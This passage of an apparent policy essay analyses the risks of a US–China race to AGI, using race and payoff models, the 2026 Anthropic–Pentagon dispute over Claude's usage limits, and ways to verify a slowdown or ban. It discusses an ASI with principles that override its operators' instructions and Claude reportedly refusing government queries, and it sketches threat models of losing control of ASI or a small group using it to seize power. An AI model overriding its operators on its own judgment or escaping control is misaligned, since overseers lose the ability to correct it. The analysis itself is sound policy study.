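| *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More hostility between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 6, for example, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams but 0.5 per cent with five.

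Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. This is a problem for Sarah Kreps's proposal that governments reveal their progress to one another, which might prevent a war but might also show a leader how close its rival is. However, secrecy isn't always safer in the model. At *e* = 0.5 in the table, the risk is lower when every team knows every team's capability than when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

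"Racing to the Precipice" recommends reducing enmity through shared technology and common aims, and encouraging teams to merge. A national AGI project would merge several companies, but it could also increase enmity by turning a commercial contest into a struggle for survival. Suppose *µ* is 1 and no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. Five companies with an enmity of 0.5 run a 60 per cent risk of disaster, while two national projects with an enmity of 1 run a 50 per cent risk. The extra hostility cancels most of the benefit of having fewer teams.

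### What the model leaves out

The percentages assume that an AI built with no precautions always causes a disaster, so they are not forecasts. If it did so only one time in five, and the other numbers from the first example stayed the same, the added risk from cutting safety would be too small to deter either team. Both would abandon every precaution, and the risk of disaster would be the full 20 per cent. Competitors who believe the technology is fairly safe would therefore take the least care.

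Armstrong and colleagues mention possible refinements, such as uncertain information about capabilities, different levels of enmity between teams, and teams that react to one another over time. They also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Their model doesn't include a regulator, theft of research, or a losing team attacking the winner's data centres.

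The model also omits the possibility that precautions could help a team to win, which may make the race look more dangerous than it is. A participant in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that developers would need some kinds of safety to make an AI effective in the real world. Customers and generals would refuse a system that ignored instructions, so competition should encourage developers to fix such obvious faults. The model fits better where a precaution slows a team down now and helps only once the system is very powerful.

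### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, the best-known advocate of racing, considers control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved problem. In a chapter summary reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*, he says the problem is solvable but that failure could easily be catastrophic. He proposes getting far enough ahead to use part of the lead for safety work during the intelligence explosion. He thought a lead of one or two years would give a reasonable margin, but a lead of one or two months would be far more dangerous.

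Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports him in the version where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. In that version, the winner's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, so a state that is far ahead can be careful and still win. But halving the enmity increases safety as much as doubling the lead, and a crash programme to get ahead would probably increase the enmity.

The lead also has to be long enough. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged American ones by seven months on average, which is less than the year or two that Aschenbrenner wanted. Even if the American programme sped up, copying and theft could keep the gap from widening.

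*Against racing to AGI* raises a different problem, using a simple model by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, development is safe as long as a developer's most capable AI stays below the level the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that warn when AI is about to pass that level, but a warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a race makes stopping hard. A race also leaves less time for research. If it doubled the pace of progress, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next arrived.

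An advocate of racing can answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that AI systems could soon do much of the safety research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose. If that worked, slowing down might delay the solution as well as the danger. But in a fierce race, developers would be tempted to use the same automated researchers to build the next model. The better they were at research, the more progress on that model a developer would give up by assigning them to safety.

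Other projects could also build an unsafe ASI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few could compete at the frontier today, but even a handful of serious projects would be a problem. If five projects each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that their ASI was safe to build, there would be a 41 per cent chance that at least one would make that mistake. A careful leader could prevent this only by stopping the others, which would risk war.

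### Have developers spent a lead on safety?

The public record gives little reason to expect that the state could keep control. In 2023, when OpenAI probably had the world's best language model, it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a "Superalignment" team set up to find ways to control artificial superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* cites a report that the team never received the promised share.

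This is one promise by one company, and computing power is an imperfect measure of effort on safety. OpenAI has also shown that it can stop, pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, as Axios reported in August 2026. That was a significant delay for a company in a close contest. But OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, and two weeks is a small part of the time Aschenbrenner hoped to spend.

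Another difficulty with his plan is that the lead he describes belongs to a country, but companies decide how to use it. An American company may be seven months ahead of its nearest Chinese competitor but only weeks ahead of another American one. If the company spent three months on safety, the United States would still be ahead of China, but the company might fall behind its American rival. A government could solve this by making all its companies slow down together. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present American government would, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether ASI would be properly aligned.

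## Who would command a military AGI at home?

An AI strong enough to dominate other states would give the people who controlled it the same power over their own citizens. Katzke and Futerman treat this as the third danger of a race to ASI. This danger remains even if the racing state avoids war and keeps control of the system. No such AI exists, but a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how one government reacted when a supplier tried to limit how its AI could be used.

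### From dominance abroad to power at home

Many advocates of racing want to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian rival. Katzke and Futerman also prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a democracy. They think winning the race would put American democracy at risk.

Advocates of a race to artificial superintelligence (ASI) assume that it could defeat the Chinese armed forces. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system could also defeat any American soldiers or police who opposed it. Citizens would be easier to dominate than a foreign power because they have no nuclear weapons. Whoever controlled the system, whether a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful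 coup far more likely.

AI would also reduce the number of people needed to use force. Rulers have always depended on others to carry out their orders, and sometimes those people refuse. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted elite troops to storm the Russian parliament. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A government whose AI flew the drones and read the intercepted messages would need far fewer willing people. This part of the argument does not require ASI, because many copies of a human-level AGI could replace soldiers and officials even if they could never find a Russian submarine.

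Secrecy would weaken the remaining checks. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing state to develop ASI quickly and without public input. Legislators can't question officials about a project they haven't heard of, and a court can't rule on it unless someone knows enough to sue.

Katzke and Futerman draw their most pessimistic point from an essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh. Republican government grew out of efforts to limit despotic power, but artificial superintelligence might be so powerful that no limit on its controllers would be credible. The best remaining hope might then be "enlightened despotism", which the framers of the American constitution were trying to avoid.

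### Laws, divided control and the right to refuse

Aschenbrenner hopes that the United States can rely on its constitution. The country has courts, elections and surveillance laws, and a president who ordered mass spying or a coup would break some of its laws. But agencies write many of the detailed rules themselves and can change them. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, bans its staff from using AI for improper large-scale monitoring of individuals. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the policy, including this ban, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". The officer must document the reasons for a waiver and cannot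 waive the law, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

A second safeguard is to divide control, for instance by requiring several officials to approve certain orders or by keeping AGI development split among several companies. This would help against a rogue executive or general, but less against a president whom all the officials obey, unless Congress or the courts also had to approve. A national project that merged the leading companies would remove some of the existing division.

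Developers could also build systems that refuse unlawful orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we want soldiers to refuse illegal commands. Deciding who writes those principles is difficult. A small group that trained the system in secret could make it loyal to themselves. A system that can refuse unlawful orders might also refuse a lawful one by mistake, perhaps while soldiers were depending on it.

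The last reply is that rule by a foreign autocracy would be worse. This is plausible, because a conqueror would have fewer ties to the people it ruled. But it justifies racing only if the danger at home is small enough. Take the earlier invented example, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an American ASI and a 20 per cent chance of disaster from a Chinese one if the United States refrains. Leave out the risk of war, and let *r* be the chance that a small group uses an American ASI, still under human control, to seize power at home. If that is as bad as the other disasters, racing is better only when

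0.9 × (1 − *r*) > 0.8, that is, *r* < 11 per cent.

If domestic despotism is only half as bad, *r* can be as high as 22 per cent. Advocates who rely on the foreign threat therefore still have to explain what would keep *r* low.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. Each contract was worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes of AI tools for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

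*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions. The Hindustan Times, relaying the New York Times, reports that 25 pages of restrictions were cut to the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

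Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not safe to use for autonomous killing or surveillance. It thought the model was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that in surveillance it might gather more about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency may lawfully buy data on people's movements, but until recently it would have needed an enormous staff to turn that data into a profile of every citizen.

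Pete Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in all his department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its usage limits.

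Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on non-military work. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC.

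### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
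| Position in November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. The government had since backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could access Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. She noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic despite portraying it as a saboteur, and had told the company "we are very close here". She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising them, which violated its right to free speech. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

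The appeals court asked whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied on evidence that Claude had turned down queries from researchers at a government agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation, and the majority thought this fear reasonable. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, while the dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

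The evidence of unreliability looks weak. The refusals were probably those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, where staff were using the commercial version of Claude, not the government one. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei also said in February that the company had never objected to any particular military operation, which is hard to reconcile with the other piece of evidence. But the majority only had to find that Hegseth could reasonably worry that Claude would fail in battle.

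In mid-July the Air Force told several of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later it told them they did not have to do so immediately, although the outcome of the litigation could change that. By September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The NSA meanwhile kept its permission to experiment with Mythos.

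Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk.

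Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. It still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A smaller company might have had to give in.

### Should a company be able to say no?

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A shell manufacturer does not choose the army's targets, and a commander in battle cannot wait for a supplier to interpret its terms of service. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses, because the armed forces then cannot be sure the AI will work when they need it.

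Michael adds that the Pentagon's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers. He argues that if they can't use Claude for weapons development or battlefield management, a product that depends on Claude is a risk. But the restrictions he describes are much wider than the two in the court's account. He may have meant different terms, or the two sides may disagree about what the limits cover.

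Anthropic's best argument is that it never had a veto over military operations. It declined to sell its product for two purposes it considered unsafe, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It could not enforce the limits by technical means or directly see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon had also worked under both restrictions without calling them a security risk, and had granted the company a top secret clearance.

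The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for unrelated civilian work, as Hegseth's original order did. Anthropic's position also has a weakness if its two limits are meant to protect Americans from their own government, because the protection depends on a company that could change its terms and would be unable to see a violation.

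### What other companies accepted

OpenAI's stated limits are at least as strict, yet the Pentagon did not blacklist the company. OpenAI's contracts rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for "high-stakes automated decisions", according to principles it published in July 2026 that are quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

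The difference may be in the wording, or in who decides whether a use breaks the rules. OpenAI says its role is to help inform decisions about military AI, not to make them alone, which is closer to what Hegseth wanted. The phrase "direct autonomous weapons" might also allow a model to propose targets to a weapon that other software controls. The published contracts do not resolve the question, because many of the documents are heavily redacted.

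Even less is public about Google and xAI. When Biddle wrote in September, The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks but was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent contracts. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted broader terms, but he was bargaining at the time.

A limit that only one of the four suppliers insists on does little to restrain the government, which can take the same work to a competitor. Such limits would restrain it more if all four kept them or if Congress wrote them into law.

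### What US rules allow an autonomous weapon to do

A promise to use AI lawfully limits its use only as much as the law does. For autonomous weapons, the main rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. The original 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

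The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also perform reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the law of war. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer might exercise that judgement over a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, for example, by deciding when to turn it on. A defence official said in 2023 that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. "All lawful uses" could therefore include a fully autonomous weapon that had passed its tests, the use that Anthropic refused to support.

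On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a revised directive.

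The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put the requirement for human judgement into law (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Even if the wording stayed just as vague, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement unless Congress changed the law. The law would also answer the democratic objection to Anthropic's limits, since elected legislators would be setting the rule.

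### If only one company had AGI

For now, the US government has the stronger position. It could switch suppliers, exclude a company from defence work and still use that company's best model when it wanted to. Anthropic could mostly just refuse and make its refusal public.

That balance could change if one company reached AGI well before the others. The government would have no equivalent supplier, so the company could demand much more. But the government would also have a stronger reason to compel the company to cooperate, and Hegseth has already threatened to use the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Whichever side won, a few executives or officials would control the system. We cannot tell from the dispute over Claude which outcome is more likely. The dispute is also not evidence that anyone would use AGI to seize power, since it was over a contract for a tool that still depends on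 soldiers and officials.

Courts would also have less time. Lin gave her final ruling six months after Trump's order, and the appeal was still open nearly three months later. Aschenbrenner forecasts that AGI could become ASI within about a year, so a case begun when a company built AGI might end after the system had far surpassed human abilities. A dispute over an order inside a secret government project might never reach court. Anthropic could publish its objections and sue because it was a private company, but engineers on the secret project would risk prison if they did the same.

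## What could states do instead?

A state that doesn't race to AGI could still buy AI-enabled weapons, develop AGI more openly or join forces with its allies, all without its rivals' consent. It could also negotiate a slowdown or a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI), but these would work only if its rivals held back too, and no government can be certain that they will.

### Is it rational to hold back?

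In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side does best by matching the other. Joint restraint is the best outcome for both, and neither has a reason to break it while it expects the other to comply.

Katzke and Futerman think a race to ASI is a trust dilemma. Even a state that raced unopposed would risk losing control of its ASI or losing its democracy, so winning is worth much less than it seems. They illustrate this with the following payoffs, where a higher number is better for the state making the choice.

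| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's payoff table matches its text only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first. If the row player's came first, as is usual, a state that held back alone would get 2 and one that raced alone would get 0. Restraint would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the paper's statement that a state should race if its rival does.

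Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*, that is, *p* > 1/9 ≈ 11 per cent.

The earlier threshold for the risk of war was also 11 per cent, by coincidence. With these payoffs, a government that thinks its rival will probably cheat should still hold back if it sees at least a one in eight chance that the rival won't.

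The threshold is low because a state that holds back while its rival races loses only 1 point compared with racing too, while a state that races while its rival holds back loses 8 points compared with holding back too. The threshold is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, so other payoffs can give very different results.

| Joint restraint | Racing alone | Both race | Restraint alone | Restraint pays if the chance that the rival holds back is above |
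|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 0 | never pays |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 56% |

When racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, as in the fourth row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. A government will see it that way if it expects complete victory and little trouble controlling ASI. The last row is still a trust dilemma, but a state that joins the race has a fair chance of staying independent. Many advocates of racing believe this, so they would need much more confidence that the rival will hold back before doing so themselves.

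*Against racing to AGI* shows how the same facts can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma or as a game in which joint restraint is worth more than racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 4 and joint restraint 3. The paper then lowers the value of racing alone to 3, because the winner might not be able to dominate the loser, and raises the value of joint restraint to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers of AI. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but someone who rejects the two arguments has no reason to accept the new ranking.

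Restraint is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma if each side can catch the other cheating in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which two countries have agreed to pause. Joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats, and a race is worth 1.0 to each. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. Cheating has no expected benefit over restraint if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the value of joint restraint.

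That figure is encouragingly low, but it also means that a country that cheated anyway would succeed two times out of three. A government that expects to lose its independence if a rival breaks out will want better odds. To detect nine out of ten breakouts in time, each country in Gan's example would have to spend more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

### How could a state check that its rival has stopped?

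Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips for months, in buildings that satellites can see. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors checking an agreement would have to confirm that the data centres a state has declared are doing what it says, and find any it hasn't declared.

The first job might go as follows:

1. The state declares its data centres, the number of chips in each, and the work they have done.
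2. Inspectors count the chips. They then repeat samples of the declared work on a secure computer and see whether they get the same results.
3. Power meters, or devices that record the data passing between chips, show how much work the data centre did in total. If the declared work explains only 80 per cent of it, the state has to account for the rest.

The second job relies more on people. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, inspectors would interview staff, and whistleblowers could report secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families and paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. The regulator gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

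States could start a whistleblower programme fairly soon, though nobody knows how well it would work against a small and loyal team. The technical tools are less ready. Baker and colleagues say that many don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested, and that states could probably evade them until engineers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors should prepare for states that spend billions of dollars on cheating.

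Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman take this point from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to show enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it helps an enemy attack. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre might also learn which military systems run there and how to cut off its electricity. A state could reduce this risk by keeping its largest training clusters away from the computers that run its military AI. Scher, like Hendrycks and colleagues, would let AI systems do some of the inspecting and report only violations, although both sides would have to trust those systems.

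In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman found that arms control is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the economy doesn't depend on the technology. Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general meets neither condition. They think ASI would meet both, because developing it would require the largest data centres and no economy depends on it yet.

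This is only partly convincing. A company training its next commercial model uses the same kind of data centre, and may not know in advance how capable the model will be. A limit on the size of training runs would spare inspectors from guessing what a developer intends. But it would stop some harmless commercial work, and companies would lobby hard against it.

### Could a state cheat with better software?

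Progress comes from better algorithms as well as from chips. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and developers can do some of the research to find them with very little equipment. Scher cites a study which found that researchers developed about half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

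A state that cheated would still find it hard to turn a clever idea into a frontier model. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full value only at scale. The state would therefore eventually need a big cluster, which is easier to detect. It would also need the right people, and Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands matter. He guesses that if governments made the research illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its present level, but he calls this speculative.

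He lists 28 possible ways of checking. Some have good precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and AI companies could have resident auditors too. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection of any site at short notice. The inspected state cannot refuse, though no member has ever demanded such an inspection. Others are less promising, such as lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable.

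Verification will get harder with time. Each improvement in algorithms reduces the number of chips needed for a given result, so a limit on chips that is strict enough today may be too loose in three years. AI systems may also take over most of the research, and a state could copy them at will and hide them more easily than a team of scientists. Verification can probably make a secret project slower and riskier for several years, but it is hard to see how it could guarantee that none exists.

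### How do the alternatives compare?

| Alternative | What it requires | How others could check | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled weapons without an AGI race | Buying and testing narrow systems, and watching rivals' progress | Satellites and intelligence on large data centres | A rival races unnoticed, or the tools gradually become AGI |
| An Apollo-style programme | Large public spending under civilian leadership | Much of the work is public | Rivals still see a bid for AGI |
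| A coalition of allies | Joint control of chips, shared security and shared benefits | Members inspect one another | Rivals feel surrounded, or members break ranks |
| An agreed slowdown | Limits or a pause in at least the United States and China | Chip counts, audits and inspections | One side advances in secret |
| A ban on ASI | Limits on training and research in every capable country | The same, plus monitoring of researchers | A hidden project, or a state that refuses to join |

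Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for mutual sabotage, MAIM, is a further alternative, but it relies on threats where the last two rely on consent.

**Pursuing AI-enabled weapons without an AGI race** is the easiest alternative to start, because a state can do it alone, and the evidence from Ukraine and the cyber tests already supports a moderate version of it.

Aguirre would back this up with law. He wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run a model. Companies that build AGI would be liable for any harm it causes, even if they had not been negligent, but this rule would not apply to companies that build more limited tools. He thinks national security agencies could help make those tools secure.

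A rival might race in the meantime, but Gan's model suggests that the leading country would have more time to react than its lead implies. A follower six months behind would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. The follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan took the 12 months as an assumption from the AI Futures Project and calculated the 81 per cent from it, so neither figure is a measurement of China. But the mechanism is plausible, since Chinese developers do train models on the answers of American ones.

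**An Apollo-style programme.** In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that the United States needs to lead in AGI, but want its programme modelled on the moon landings instead of the atomic bomb. Matt Chessen is a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the first head of the Pentagon office now called the Super Intelligence Office. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of national income a year, or around $100 billion today. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was public and under civilian control.

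Their programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for applications in schools, hospitals and cyber defence. It would also fund safety research, approaches to AGI that companies neglect, and new power stations. Like Ding and Dafoe, who compared AI to electricity, they expect a general-purpose technology rather than a "wonder weapon". They also warn that the United States might lose a building contest with China, which planned 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035.

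This plan is good for spreading AI through an economy but much weaker for avoiding a race. Apollo was part of a race against the Soviet Union, and as Chessen and Martell acknowledge, its guidance and propulsion technology had military uses. Chinese officials who believed that AGI would be decisive would hardly feel safer just because a civilian agency was building it. They could at least see more of the agency's work, which would make surprise and misjudgement less likely. But the programme would not be fully open, since it would also have to protect its most expensive models from theft.

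**A coalition of allies.** The coalition of democracies that Amodei proposed in 2024 would still be in a race with its rivals. It might reduce competition among its members and leave more time for safety, but it would alarm those rivals as much as an American project would.

A coalition could instead use its control of the chip supply to bargain. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, most of them in the United States or friendly countries. Baker and colleagues suggest that, with good verification, exporters could check how a customer uses its chips instead of refusing to sell to whole countries. China might accept inspections in return for better chips. But the offer will lose its appeal as Chinese chipmakers improve, and some coalition members might prefer to sell without conditions.

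### An agreed slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. According to ANI, Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

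The responses are weaker than they look. Evaluators inside a company may find problems, but they don't slow development unless somebody acts on their findings. The second step would directly affect speed, but neither company committed to it. An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, so only the third step, which governments alone can take, addresses the fear of falling behind. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reports.

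The AI Futures Project has a more detailed proposal called Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, let inspectors count its chips, and train models only in audited data centres.

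Gan finds that a pause like this gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. Both countries keep buying chips for ordinary uses, so a country that cheats in the second year has more computing power than one that cheats on the first day. It needs less time to catch up, so the other side has to watch more closely. In his example, cooperation is worth 1.5 to each country before subtracting the cost of monitoring. The table shows how quickly that cost approaches 1.5.

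| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.50 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The pause could last 18.9 months before monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, far short of the five years in Plan A. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting. If monitoring costs stayed the same, sharing safety research equally would extend the limit from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

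These dates are not predictions. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and he assumes computing power doubles every six months. That growth is the only reason for the time limit, so an agreement that also froze the number of chips would avoid it. His example may exaggerate the temptation to cheat. In his model, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would overtake the waiting leader, but after restarting, the leader would still be the first to surpass human experts in every field. Cheating would benefit the follower only if it could do something decisive with its temporary lead.

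The benefit of a pause is also uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a two-year joint pause with continued safety research lowers this to 7 per cent. But the 7 per cent figure depends on the first country to finish somehow ending the danger from both projects. If the second country also completes its project, the risk after the same pause is 79 per cent. A slowdown would therefore need rules for what happens when it ends.

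### A ban on ASI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt AI progress until developers could continue safely. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that artificial superintelligence (ASI) could wipe out humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that brought ASI closer or made cheating harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI. Unlike Plan A, the draft sets no date for resuming development.

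Under a ban, unlike a slowdown, neither side would have to worry about who would be ahead when development resumed, unless it expected the ban to collapse. But a ban would have to last much longer, through many changes of government, while better algorithms made ASI easier to build. It would also have to cover every country with enough chips, or developers might move to one that had not signed.

Someone would have to enforce a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike. Katzke and Futerman reply that this should rarely be necessary, since no rational state would want to build ASI once it understood the danger and trusted others to hold back. Their argument applies only to governments that share their view of the risks, but a ban is mainly meant to stop leaders who think ASI will be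 easy to control.

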